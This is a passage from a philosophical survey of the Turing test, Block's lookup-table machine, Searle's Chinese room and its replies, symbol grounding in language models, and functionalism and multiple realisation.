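Shieber's positive argument is about what a judge can learn from the test. He compares the test to an interactive proof, an idea computer scientists introduced in 1985. In an interactive proof, a verifier asks a prover unpredictable questions and accepts a small, known chance of being fooled, whereas in an ordinary proof one person checks an argument that another has written down.

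In one of his examples, the prover claims that two large networks of dots and lines are connected in different ways. The verifier secretly picks one, shuffles its dots and asks the prover which network it picked. If the networks differ, a sufficiently powerful prover can always tell. If they are the same apart from their labels, the shuffled copy contains no clue and the prover has to guess. The chance of guessing right ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024.

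Shieber applies this to conversation. Suppose that a machine has a general capacity for conversation if it would reply sensibly in more than half of all possible conversations. A judge tries k conversations chosen at random, and passes the machine if it replies sensibly in more than three quarters of them. The probability that a machine without the capacity passes is then less than

e^(−k/16).

For 100 conversations this is about 1 in 500, and for 1,000 it is about 1 in 10^27. A machine that types random letters might pass one test by extraordinary luck, but it would not keep passing.

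The next step is to rule out a table. A small one could hold the conversations that actually take place. But if the sample shows that the machine could also handle a large share of the conversations that never took place, a table would need entries for those too. Their number grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, and for conversations of a minute or more it exceeds what the universe can store. The machine must therefore have what Shieber regards as a compact capacity, one that doesn't need exponentially growing storage. Even if the universe could hold 10^1200 bits, about four minutes of conversation would expose a table.

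Shieber presents this as an analogy, not a formal proof, and one weak point is the random sample, because real judges don't choose at random from all possible conversations. He notes that they can do better than random selection by basing each question on the earlier answers. But they can also do worse if they keep to familiar topics, because a machine with a large stock of replies on those topics will look more capable than it is. The judge also has to make sure the machine has no outside help. Shieber describes a six-line program that passes two Turing tests at once by sending each judge's messages to the other, as Jones did with the grandmasters.

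He explicitly claims only to have defeated Block's argument against the test, not to have proved that passing it is sufficient for intelligence. To prove that, one would also have to show that a compact capacity to converse is always intelligent.

### Does an efficient program have to be intelligent?

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2011) explains why many people find that further claim attractive. Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if the resources it needs grow no faster than some polynomial in the problem's size n, such as n², and inefficient if they grow exponentially, as 2^n does. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps, so doubling the number of digits quadruples the work. By contrast, doubling the length of a conversation roughly squares the size of the table.

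Aaronson describes how critics have used this difference to answer Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about a program that converses without understanding. They agree that a giant table would understand nothing, but point out that it could not fit into the observable universe. To explain how a compact program could converse using so little memory, one would have to suppose that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. If that is right, two programs could give exactly the same outputs, and only the efficient one would have a mind.

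Aaronson finds this reply extremely interesting but is reluctant to endorse it, with good reason. Compactness is strong evidence that a program uses general rules instead of stored answers, but a pocket calculator also adds using compact rules, and few people think it understands arithmetic.

Aaronson argues that if conversations have any maximum length, a finite table of replies exists mathematically, so some program could in theory pass the test. Anyone who thinks no computer could pass must therefore argue that every successful program would need an impossible amount of time or memory. Aaronson knew of no compelling evidence for this claim in 2011, and the long conversations people now have with language models are strong evidence against it.

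Block had already considered Dennett's proposal to add efficiency to the definition of intelligence. One of his three replies was that a limit on how a system searches or stores its answers is a condition on its internal process, so anyone who adds it has accepted psychologism. This seems right, and it applies to Shieber's compact capacity too. Another was that the condition is either too weak or too strong. If a system only has to postpone exponential growth until the test is over, some smaller version of the table might still qualify. If it has to avoid such growth altogether, people might not qualify, because human brains may only postpone it.

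Block's third reply describes another machine, which starts with the position, velocity and charge of every particle in your body. It computes how all the particles will move as light from the screen reaches your eyes. These include the particles in your typing fingers, so the machine types whatever you would have typed. It needs no table of conversations, and to go on for a second hour, it just keeps solving the same equations. Block thinks this machine isn't intelligent either, because it only calculates the paths of particles to mimic you doing philosophy, and does no philosophy itself. If he is right, a compact capacity to converse is not enough for intelligence, and Shieber's argument, which excludes the table, can't exclude this machine in the same way.

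However, this example is much less convincing than the table. Everything that happens in your brain has a counterpart in the calculation, so it would be hard to call the processing too simple. Block admitted that he had given only part of an argument. He then described machines that simulate a person's neurons or psychological mechanisms, and doubted that they would think either. According to Shieber, Block told him in 2002 that what he had written about the last of these went too far.

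### Could the table be an intelligent program in disguise?

McDermott disputes the assumption, shared by nearly everyone else in this debate, that the table would be unintelligent. He asks where the table could have come from. Suppose scientists had written a program that accurately models Aunt Bertha's mind. The program reads a remark, works out a reply from its store of beliefs, updates the store, types the reply and waits for the next remark.

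Software tools called compilers often speed up programs by doing some of the work in advance. If a program performs the same action three times in a loop, for example, a compiler may write the action out three times so that the computer doesn't have to keep checking whether to stop. McDermott imagines taking this to an absurd extreme. The interrogator's first remark can be any of a finite number of sentences, so the compiler creates a separate branch for each. Within a branch the remark is fixed, so the compiler can calculate the program's reply and updated beliefs in advance. It does the same for every possible second remark, and so on until it has covered the whole hour.

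By then the program no longer needs its store of beliefs. If the interrogator says early on that his name is Pradeep, the original program records this as a belief. In the final version, every branch where he later asks what his name is already contains the right answer. The program is now a list of instructions for what to type after each possible series of remarks, which is equivalent to Block's table. The compiler makes all these changes automatically, and none of them affects what the interrogator sees. McDermott asks at what point the program stopped being intelligent. He finds no plausible answer, and concludes that nobody can simply dismiss the possibility that the table is intelligent.

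He also has an explanation of why the machine seems so stupid. People imagine a clerk who looks up answers without understanding them, and mistake the clerk's ignorance for the machine's. But the table as a whole would talk as if it remembered being asked three arithmetic problems, and never as if it remembered looking anything up.

This is an ingenious reply, but the lack of a clear dividing line proves little. You can turn a heap of sand into something that isn't a heap by removing one grain at a time, though no single grain makes the difference. A more specific problem is that the compiler has to run the model of Aunt Bertha on each remark to calculate her response in advance. If the model thinks when it runs, then it did its thinking while the compiler was working, and the table contains only the results.

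McDermott himself rejects a table written by people for a similar reason. He imagines actors who prepare Aunt Bertha's replies one turn ahead of the interrogator, then two turns ahead, and eventually for the whole hour. He argues that the machine remains a channel for the actors' minds at every stage. A table that a compiler filled by running the model seems to be a channel for the model's mind in the same way. McDermott calls the compiler's changes mindless, but they include working out all the model's replies.

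McDermott's argument addresses Block's claim about logical possibility more directly than Shieber's does. Shieber shows that the table can't exist in this universe, whereas McDermott asks what it would be like if it did. But McDermott assumes that a program keeps its mental states through any automatic change that preserves its outputs, which psychologism denies. Someone who already thinks the process matters can say that the compiler replaced a process that involves thinking with one that doesn't. McDermott's argument gives such a person some reason to be less sure about the toaster, but it doesn't refute their view.

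### Is something wrong with the machine's behaviour?

The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees with Block that the machine lacks intelligence but disagrees about why. In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), he argues that the reason is its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. On his view, the example supports a version of behaviourism. He adopts Wittgenstein's idea that, as far as psychology is concerned, there could be chaos inside a person's head.

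For this to work, the machine's behaviour must differ in some way from an intelligent speaker's. The machine does run out of replies after its last stored sentence, and it has no information about anything that happened after the programmers finished. The tree version also gives the same answers every time someone restarts it and types the same remarks. Block replies to the first two points. People can't talk for ever either, because they die, and an intelligent castaway might know nothing about the past 25 years. Programmers could also keep adding to the tape without ever hearing the interrogator.

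The third point is harder to assess. Someone who lost all memory of a conversation might respond in much the same way the second time, and nobody would conclude that she had been unintelligent the first time. The version of the machine that picks its strings at random also does not always repeat itself. A behaviourist could object instead that the machine never does anything with the things it talks about. But that objection does not apply to the robot version of the table, which Block designed to act as a person would in every situation it could meet. If the robot's behaviour matches a person's throughout its life, a behaviourist has to either accept that it is intelligent or count how it produces its movements as part of its behaviour, which would make the internal process relevant again.

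## Does the Chinese room show that running a program is never understanding?

Block thinks his table machine understands nothing because its processing is too simple, which leaves open that a better program might understand. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the American philosopher John Searle (1980) argues that no program is enough for understanding, even one that copies a human mind step by step.

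### Alone with a rulebook

Searle's example was a program that Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out of the restaurant without paying. People asked whether he ate the hamburger say no, though the story doesn't mention it. Schank's program could give the same answer because it held general information about restaurants, which the group called a script. Searle uses "strong AI" for the view that such a program literally understands the story and explains how people understand it. He has no objection to "weak AI", which treats programs as tools for studying the mind.

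Searle suggests testing a theory of the mind by asking what it would be like if your own mind worked that way. So he imagines himself locked in a room with Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, and the writing looks to him like meaningless squiggles. People outside give him three batches of Chinese symbols, with English instructions for matching the symbols by shape and handing certain ones back. Unknown to him, they call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions, and they call what he hands back answers. In time, his answers become as good as a native speaker's. He also gets stories in English and answers questions about them. To someone outside, his answers in both languages are equally good, but he understands only the English stories. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so he concludes that it understands nothing either.

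Others had imagined people doing a computer's work before Searle did. *The Chinese Room Argument*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mentions a chess program that Turing wrote on paper in the 1940s, which someone who had never heard of chess could follow. In a 1961 short story by Anatoly Mickevich, 1,400 students in a stadium pass binary numbers to one another for four hours and learn the next day that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese. Searle's version has only one worker, so readers can put themselves in his place and ask whether they would understand.

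### The argument in steps

The encyclopedia sums up the basic argument like this:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore, strong AI is false.

The story supports the second step. In 1984 Searle published a more general argument:

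1. Programs are purely formal (syntactic).
2. Human minds have mental contents (semantics).
3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor is sufficient for it.
4. Therefore, programs by themselves neither constitute minds nor are sufficient for them.

Syntax here means the shapes of symbols and the rules for rearranging them, and semantics means what the symbols are about. The room supports the third premise because Searle has all the syntax but doesn't know what the symbols mean.

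In the philosopher David Chalmers's parody of this argument, recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. The mistake is to overlook that following a recipe, unlike the recipe itself, is a physical process that changes flour and butter. Running a program is a physical process too. One possible answer, from Searle's paper, is that the physical properties of a particular computer don't belong to the program. The same program could run on water pipes, or on a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. But all these devices share a pattern of causes and effects. Functionalists think the right pattern is enough for a mind, and the four steps don't show that they are wrong.

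Searle's conclusion covers every program, including any that a Chinese speaker's own brain may run. He warned readers not to take the room as just another case of two systems that give the same answers in different ways, which he wrote "is not the point at all". If he is right, even what Pylyshyn calls strong equivalence between a computer and a person would not make the computer understand. Finding that a language model works through a problem exactly as people do would therefore not show that it understands the problem. Block's argument is much narrower than Searle's, and Block was one of the first to defend the systems reply to Searle.

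Searle thinks that brains are machines, and that Martians with brains made of different stuff might understand things too. But he argues that a machine would need causal powers equal to the brain's, which it can't get from a program alone. He compares understanding to photosynthesis, since nobody expects a computer simulation of photosynthesis to produce sugar. A program that simulates a pocket calculator, however, does produce correct sums. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes weak AI as the view that even a computer's calculation is only "as-if" calculation, and Searle does say that when a computer prints 4, it has no idea that the symbol means 4. The photosynthesis comparison can't settle his dispute with his opponents, because they disagree about whether understanding is more like making sugar or more like adding.

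### Could something else in the room understand?

The systems reply is that the man is only one part of a larger system, which also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese even though the man doesn't. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and symbols, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for hamburger. Searle adds that if an input, an output and a program in between were enough for understanding, a stomach would understand things too, because one can describe digestion as information processing. This addition is weak, because people couldn't hold a conversation with a stomach, however they decided in advance to interpret its contents.

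Memorising the rules does not refute the reply, because a part of a person can do things that the person can't. The philosopher Jack Copeland points out that modules in the brain solve the tensor equations needed to catch a cricket ball, which few cricketers could solve themselves. The philosopher David Cole suggests asking the room personal questions in Chinese, such as "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers will give details, memories and opinions that aren't Searle's and that he may never have heard of. The program might also answer questions in Korean, as a different character who denies knowing any Chinese.

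Cole concludes that if anyone understands the Chinese questions, it is not Searle, so Searle's failure to understand them doesn't show that nobody does. This version of the reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the virtual mind reply, holds that a running program may create a mind distinct from the person or machine that runs it.

Searle thinks it absurd that there might be a second mind in his head, and says that his critics assume there is one because the answers are right. He has a point, since Cole shows only who would understand if anyone did. But Searle set out to prove that running the program produces no understanding at all, and his story shows only that it produces none in him.

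### A robot body and a simulated brain

Supporters of the robot reply accept that a computer shut in a room understands nothing, but argue that a robot with a camera, arms and legs could. People know what hamburgers are because they have seen and eaten them, or have heard about them from people who have, and a robot could learn what they are in much the same way. Searle answers that they have conceded that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this and is still only matching symbols.

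The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that a little man in a robot's head is the wrong kind of link between symbols and the world, and that its failure doesn't show that every link would fail. This is a good objection, although Fodor could not say what the right kind of link was. It defends the possibility of a machine that understands, but accepting it means giving up strong AI as Searle defined it, because running the program would no longer be enough for understanding.

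According to the brain simulator reply, a program could reproduce every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. If the computer running it doesn't understand Chinese, it is hard to see how the speaker can. Searle responds by imagining a man who opens and closes valves in a huge system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in the speaker's brain. When he has turned all the right valves, the Chinese answers come out at the far end. Searle says neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. In his view, the program copies the order in which the neurons fire but not their power to produce mental states.

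The encyclopedia points out that this argument now rests on the feeling that plumbing couldn't understand Chinese, rather than on what the man fails to understand, since he only keeps the water moving. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland explain why such feelings can mislead. They imagine someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light and concludes that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves. Light does consist of them, but a hand moves a magnet far too slowly to produce waves that anyone can see. Similarly, a system of pipes may seem stupid partly because people picture a few pipes and one slow man. The Churchlands agree with Searle that his original room doesn't understand Chinese, but they attribute this to the kind of program it runs.

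Replacing a person's neurons one at a time is a harder case for Searle. Pylyshyn imagined swapping them for chips that respond to every signal just as the neurons did. You would keep talking as you do now, but if Searle is right, you would eventually stop meaning anything by it. In the encyclopedia's version, a patient called Otto receives artificial neurons that Searle operates by radio from his room. The lack of a sharp dividing line proves no more here than it did with McDermott's compiler, because Otto's understanding might fade gradually. But it would have to fade without changing anything he says, including his assurances that he understands, and it is hard to imagine what could show that this had happened.

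### How anyone knows that other people understand

According to the other minds reply, Searle can judge whether other people understand Chinese only by their behaviour, so if a computer behaves equally well, he ought to say that it understands too. Searle answers that the problem is what he is attributing to other people when he says that they have mental states, not how he knows that they have them. He argues that it can't be just a program and its outputs, because those can exist without the mental state.

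This addresses the constitutive question and leaves the evidential one open. The systems, robot and brain simulator replies are about what would make it true that something understands. The other minds reply is about what entitles anybody to believe it, so it is the most relevant of the four to judging a real machine. Rapaport (2026) notes in *Has AI Succeeded?* that people judge whether someone is intelligent by what the person says and does, not by finding out how the person's neurons fire. He doesn't conclude that language models are intelligent, since he thinks their output still falls short in many ways, such as showing too little concern for truth.

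Searle considers a robot that has a simulated brain and behaves indistinguishably from a person. He agrees that people who knew nothing else about the robot would find it rational, and indeed "irresistible", to believe that it had mental states, even without examining its brain. But he thinks they should change their minds if they learned that a formal program accounted for everything it did. He still attributes mental states to apes and dogs because he can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise and can see that they are made of much the same stuff as people.

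Searle therefore accepts that behaviour is good evidence of understanding, but thinks that facts about the process can outweigh it. It is hard to say why finding a program behind the robot's behaviour should outweigh it. A complete account of your neurons might also explain every word you say without mentioning what you mean, and nobody would infer that you mean nothing. Searle himself says that people run any number of programs. Learning that a program explains the robot's behaviour is a reason for doubt only if programs can't produce understanding on their own, which is the conclusion of his argument. Someone who rejects the argument can still have doubts about particular programs, such as Block's table, but not about programs in general.

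Being made of similar stuff also can't help us decide whether visitors like Dummett's Martian understand. The encyclopedia notes that waiting for a brain scan might offend them, which could be risky. Searle says that whether Martians have mental states is an empirical question, but he doesn't say which causal powers matter, so a scientist examining a Martian brain wouldn't know what to look for.

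### Can a system learn meaning from text alone?

A narrower argument applies only to systems that learn from text. Someone who tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese will look up one word, find others, look those up and go round in circles. They can escape only if some of the words are connected to things in the world. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem in 1990. He defends Searle against the systems reply but thinks that a body matters.

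In a blog post, *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (2025), Harnad applies this to language models. He distinguishes T2, a Turing test in words alone, from T3, which also requires a robot that can perceive and act on the things words refer to. A robot could ground some words directly, by learning to sort things into categories, and then use those words to ground others. Language models, he says, pass T2 "by cheating", because they draw on a vast amount of text written by people whose words are grounded.

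The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar case in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus listens in and becomes very good at predicting one person's replies, though it has never seen any of the things they discuss. It then cuts the cable and replies in that person's place. Bender and Koller thought the octopus might manage small talk but would fail if the other person needed urgent help with something new, such as using sticks to fight off a bear. This prediction has not held up for current language models, which give sensible advice about many unfamiliar problems, though they learn from far more text than two people could ever send each other. But their good advice doesn't refute Bender and Koller's main claim, that a system trained only on the form of language can't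 learn what it means.

One reply comes from causal theories of reference. Cappelen and Dever quote Bender and Koller's remark that the octopus couldn't pick out the right object from several, and call this an "insane standard". They have never been to the Tianzi mountains in China, but they can still write about them. According to the philosopher Saul Kripke, a name refers to something because a chain of speakers leads back to the occasion when somebody first gave it that name. You can refer to the logician Kurt Gödel even if everything you believe about him is wrong.

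The text that language models learn from is full of words with such histories, so a model's words might inherit their reference. But Kripke thought a speaker must intend to use a name for the same thing as the person she learned it from, and, as Millière and Buckner note, it isn't clear that models intend anything. Some philosophers answer that a model's design has the same effect as the intention, because it makes the model follow established usage, while others think mechanical repetition is enough.

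Even if a causal theory of reference is right, reference is much less than understanding. The symbols Searle hands out of the room are ordinary Chinese words, and on such a theory they refer to hamburgers whether he knows it or not. The philosopher Emma Borg also separates the two in language models. She holds that their sentences have a meaning that depends on the human community, but that the models lack the "original intentionality" that conscious understanding requires. Causal theories are therefore a better answer to the claim that a model's words are meaningless than to Searle's argument about understanding.

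Inferential-role theories are more promising because they explain what it takes to have a concept. On these theories, a concept gets its meaning from its connections with other concepts. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), whom Millière and Buckner discuss, use the example of a perpetual motion machine. None exists, but people learn what the phrase means from how it relates to ideas such as energy and friction. Text contains much evidence about such relations. If a model's internal states are related in the same ways, the model might have the concept.

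Critics doubt that learning which words tend to go together amounts to learning which claims follow from which. They also object that if every concept depends on all the others, changing one belief may change what they all mean. Block's own version of the theory included links to perception and action, which a system that only reads and writes seems to lack.

Many current systems do more than that. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses "language model" broadly enough to include networks that process images and commands to software tools, and it also covers models that connect vision and language to action. An agent that runs a program, reads the error message and corrects its code is learning from something other than human prose. Harnad should count a robot that learns about cups by handling them as progress, though perhaps not an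 agent that handles only files. Searle would say that nothing important has changed, because the picture of a cup reaches the network as a list of numbers, just as the camera's signals reached him as more Chinese. Fodor's question of which links with the world are the right ones therefore comes up again.

Cappelen and Dever take ChatGPT's answers at face value without waiting for this question to be settled. They argue that ChatGPT talks about Paris, so it must meet the conditions for reference, whatever they are. A sceptic reasons in the opposite direction, arguing that ChatGPT can't talk about Paris because it doesn't meet those conditions. Cappelen and Dever also think that the experience of hundreds of millions of users counts for far more than how a few people react to a story about an octopus or a locked room. But Searle already accepts that the answers look perfect to everyone outside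 his room, so the number of satisfied users would not persuade him.

### Is a trained network anything like the room?

Programmers wrote the rules for Schank's program, whereas a language model develops its own way of working during training. Kim, in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, argues that the room persuades people because of two features that trained networks lack. One is a fixed rulebook that treats every symbol as a separate item, so that "mountain" is no more related to "river" than to any other word. A trained network represents words as long lists of numbers, and related words have similar lists. The other is that the man has no idea what kind of question he is answering, whereas some models can report on their own internal states, though unreliably. Kim thinks these differences weaken the intuition behind Searle's argument but don't refute its conclusion. Nonzero's newsletter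 article *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* goes further and says that language models "fatally" undermine the argument.

Kim's conclusion is the better one, because Searle's argument doesn't require anyone to have written the rules. Searle could work from a printout of a language model's parameters and instructions for multiplying and adding them. He would understand the arithmetic and still know no Chinese. But if each of a trillion parameters required one multiplication and one addition, and he did one operation a second, a single token would take him about 63,000 years. The Churchlands' warning about the magnet applies strongly here, because nobody can picture this process well enough to trust their intuition about it.

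Kim also divides understanding into three parts: capturing the structure of the world, having access to one's own states, and conscious experience. Kim rates the room close to zero for structure because its rulebook is arbitrary, but this doesn't fit Searle's story. Searle says his answers are as good as a native speaker's, and a rulebook of any feasible size could achieve that only if it captured a great deal about hamburgers, restaurants and customers who storm out. Kim's description is closer to the simple programs of 1980 than to the one Searle imagined.

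### Where content comes from

We can't use the Chinese room to test who understands. No question would reveal that the man inside doesn't understand Chinese, because Searle stipulates that his answers are perfect, and looking inside would help only someone who already knew what to look for. But Searle is right that a full account of understanding has to explain how anything inside a system comes to be about something, such as hamburgers. This is as much a problem for brains as for computers. The inventor Ray Kurzweil notes that a brain works by changing the concentrations of chemicals that mean nothing in themselves.

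Millière and Buckner describe the kind of explanation of representation that many philosophers now favour. An internal state represents something if it reliably carries information about that thing, the system uses the information to guide what it does, and the state can be wrong. Suppose flies trigger a state in a frog's brain, and bees sometimes do too. If the state represented whatever caused it, it would mean "fly or bee" and could never be wrong. The usual solution is to ask what the state is for. If evolution preserved it because it helped frogs catch flies, it represents flies, and a frog that snaps at a bee is mistaken.

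Training might give a language model's internal states a function, as evolution did for the frog's. Predicting the next token seems to favour states that track text rather than the world. However, Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that further training can give a model states whose function is to track the world, particularly when developers train it on people's preferences between answers. Searle would probably object that such a function exists only relative to the people who describe it. His own suggestion, that biology supplies the meaning, does not explain how it does so. On Mollo and Millière's account, two models could give identical answers while only one of them had states about the world, and the difference would lie in how each was trained and what its internal states do.

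## If functionalism is true, how alike inside must two systems be?

Many of Searle's critics are functionalists. They hold that a state is mental because of its causal role, whatever material it occurs in. Pain, for example, is the state that injuries cause and that makes people wince, worry and reach for a plaster. On this view, a machine could understand something if its internal states played the right roles. But two systems may share part of their causal organisation and differ in the rest, so functionalists have to say how much of that organisation matters.

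### Functionalism and behaviourism

Functionalists agree with behaviourists that inputs and outputs matter, but they also require the right causes and effects in between. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block (1978) illustrates this with a machine that sells Coke for ten cents and has two internal states. In the first state, a ten-cent coin produces a Coke, while a five-cent coin produces nothing but puts the machine into the second state. In the second state, a five-cent coin produces a Coke, a ten-cent coin produces a Coke and five cents in change, and either coin returns the machine to the first state. Nothing else about the two states matters, so they could be two positions of a lever or two voltages in a chip.

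A second machine could keep a list of every coin it has ever received and work through the whole list each time someone inserts another, to calculate the customer's credit. It would sell the same Cokes and give the same change as the first machine. If all the lists that leave five cents of credit count as one state, and all those that leave none count as another, it has the same two states as the first machine. But if each list counts as a separate state, it enters a new one with every coin. So even for drinks machines, whether two systems share their internal states depends on the grain, meaning how finely one describes them.

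### Three kinds of functionalism

In *The nature of mental states* (1967), Putnam proposed that pain is "a functional state of a whole organism". His version, machine functionalism, describes an organism with a table like the Coke machine's, but far larger. For each internal state and sensory input, the table gives the probability of each action and next state. Two systems share a mental state if the same table describes both and they are in the same state of that table. When two systems give the same answers by different algorithms, whether one table fits both depends on how much of their working it includes. A table of only questions and sums fits both a program that carries digits and one that looks up its answers, but adding the carried digits to the table rules out the second.

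The philosopher David Lewis started from common sense instead. He proposed collecting everything that everybody knows about mental states and using it to define them all together. In Block's toy example, common sense contains only two claims: skin damage causes pain, which causes worry and a cry of "Ouch", and worry causes a wrinkled brow. Replacing "pain" and "worry" with "some state" turns these claims into a definition. Someone is in pain if she is in a state that is caused by skin damage and that causes both a cry of "Ouch" and a second state, which causes a wrinkled brow. Block points out that a machine with artificial skin, a movable brow and a tape recording could easily meet this definition without feeling pain. A longer list of common-sense claims would rule out that machine. But common sense includes no claims about algorithms, so on this view two systems that calculate differently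 can both understand arithmetic if their beliefs, doubts and intentions affect one another as people expect.

Psychofunctionalists, among whom Block counts Jerry Fodor, take the roles from scientific psychology. Common sense is often wrong, and it doesn't cover states that few people have noticed. If psychologists discovered that people compare numbers in a particular way, that way would become part of the role. Two systems that give the same answers by different algorithms could therefore be in different mental states, even if everyone who talked to them would say they had the same beliefs. This view is close to Pylyshyn's requirement that both systems use the same algorithm on the same basic operations.

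Some functionalists require much less internal similarity. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, argues that beliefs and intelligence depend only on which signals a brain sends to the body in response to the signals it receives, not on the wiring in between. He accepts that even a version of Block's lookup table would have beliefs. In this version, an enormous Excel workbook receives signals from a person's senses and radios the right instructions to the muscles. Pelczar counts Lewis as this kind of functionalist, which is debatable because Lewis also defines mental states by their effects on one another.

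One of Pelczar's arguments is that natural selection favoured brains both for their cognitive abilities and for making bodies respond to the world in useful ways, so the abilities must consist in responding in those ways. This doesn't follow. Selection favours camouflage because camouflaged animals get eaten less often, but camouflage doesn't consist in getting eaten less often, since a foul taste can have the same effect. Pelczar grants that thinking might have as much to do with how brains do their job as with the fact that they do it, though he finds the arguments for that view inadequate.

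### Can very different brains share a mental state?

Putnam used functionalism to attack the theory that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state, just as water is H₂O. The University of Notre Dame's *Putnam on identity theory* quotes his claim that the theory fails if even one mental state occurs in both a mammal and an octopus but has a different physical basis in each. Philosophers call this multiple realisation. The OECS entry on the subject gives memory as an example, which depends on the hippocampus in people and on structures called mushroom bodies in bees.

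Bechtel and Mundale (1999), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, object that such examples describe mental states coarsely, so that a person and an octopus both feel pain, but describe brains in enough detail that the two differ. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that if we described nervous systems as loosely as the word "pain" describes mental states, we would find much in common between people and octopuses. If we described both pain and brains in more detail, we would find differences in their brains, but also in what causes their pain and what it leads to.

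Experiments on ferrets show that when different brain tissue seems to support the same ability, the abilities can turn out to be less similar, and the tissue less different, than they first appeared. Researchers redirected the animals' optic nerves to a part of the brain that normally handles hearing, and the ferrets could still see. But the OECS reports that, according to critics, they saw much less well than ordinary ferrets, and the rewired region had developed some of the anatomy of a normal visual area.

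Polger and Shapiro, in *The Multiple Realization Book*, propose a stricter test. Two things realise the same kind in different ways only if they differ in how they do the job that defines that kind, and by more than the usual variation within a type. Corkscrews with red and blue handles fail the test because colour has nothing to do with pulling corks. A slightly longer handle affects how a corkscrew works, but only within the usual variation. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews contrasts these minor differences with that between a waiter's corkscrew and one with two levers. By this test, a system that adds by carrying and one that looks up sums realise addition in different ways, but a grey laptop and a white one running the same program do not. Polger and Shapiro conclude that the evidence for widespread multiple realisation of mental states is much weaker than most philosophers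 suppose.

Artificial neural networks are a harder case for the critics. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, argue that to say a network and a person have the same brain area, one would have to define the area purely by what it does, not by its anatomy. But then the area could exist in silicon as well as in tissue, so brain areas would themselves be multiply realisable. This is a good reply to anyone who hopes to avoid multiple realisation by describing brains more coarsely. It doesn't show that any network understands anything, because one has to establish that a system has a mental state before counting it as a new way of having that state.

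Cao raises a different worry, that few materials may be able to play a given role. Neurons do much more than pass on electrical pulses. They respond to diffusing gases such as nitric oxide and depend on neighbouring cells called astrocytes, which help regulate their connections. The chips in Pylyshyn's thought experiment would have to do all of this to play exactly the same role as neurons. Cao also warns against inferring too much from outputs. A chess program can announce its move by voice, show it on a screen or push a piece, but only because people can easily translate between the three. The process that chose the move may be much harder to transfer.

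Cao's argument is strongest against copying a whole human mind, and Cao is agnostic or even optimistic about machines that share a narrow ability. Fewer of the brain's details matter for comparing fractions than for everything a person thinks and feels in a day. If a task can be done well in only a few ways, systems that succeed at it may have to resemble one another. Researchers can measure this resemblance in neural networks.

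McGrath and Russin add that the inside of a system can still be useful evidence, even given multiple realisation. People can play chess with carved pieces or with coconuts in the sand, so being a pawn doesn't depend on shape. But someone trying to work out the rules by watching would learn a lot from seeing eight identical pieces in the front row. Similarly, details of a brain or a network can reveal which roles its states play, even if states in other systems could play the same roles without those details.

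### Liberalism and chauvinism

Block argued that functionalists face a dilemma over how finely to describe functional roles. They credit mindless things with minds if their descriptions are too coarse, which he calls liberalism, and deny minds to beings that have them if their descriptions are too fine, which he calls chauvinism. He doubted that any version of functionalism could avoid both.

The coarsest descriptions mention only a pattern of inputs, states and outputs, without specifying what any of them are. Block imagines a rich sheikh who takes control of Bolivia's economy and manipulates its finances until they match the pattern of his own mind. Block thinks the economy would obviously still have no mental states. Functionalists can exclude the economy by specifying the inputs and outputs, but if they specify outputs such as movements of arms and legs, they also exclude any intelligent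 creature shaped like a snake.

Block's best-known example has the right inputs and outputs. He imagines a body just like yours, but with a hollow head full of little men. Lights show them which signals are arriving from the senses, buttons send signals to the muscles, and a card on the wall shows the current state. Each man has a single task. One, for instance, waits until the card reads G and light 17 comes on, then presses button 191 and changes the card to M. Together they carry out the machine table that describes you. In a larger version, the billion people of China do the same for an hour, using two-way radios and letters displayed on satellites. Block calls such systems homunculi-heads. Machine functionalism implies that they have your mental states, which he finds absurd.

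Block accepts that a thinking system could be made up of smaller intelligent beings. He imagines tiny aliens whose spaceships behave exactly like the particles in your body, and he thinks you could gradually come to consist of such ships and go on thinking as before. His main doubt about homunculi-heads is whether they would feel anything. He accepts that if the little men carried out the operations psychology finds in people, and not just any table that produces the same behaviour, there would be good reason to credit the system with beliefs and memories. The homunculi-head is therefore a weaker objection to functionalism about understanding than about pain. It may still count against crediting a system with understanding merely because it fits a coarse table.

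Block's Martians illustrate the opposite mistake, which is to require too much internal likeness. Block imagines that humans and Martians trade, enjoy each other's films and read each other's scientific journals. Then psychologists discover that the two species differ inside as if their designers had made opposite choices. Where one species has an inborn skill, the other learns it. One stores many results in memory, while the other stores few and calculates more. One reasons from many axioms with few rules, and the other from few axioms with many rules. Psychofunctionalism based on human psychology would imply that the Martians believe and understand nothing, which Block calls "crude human chauvinism".

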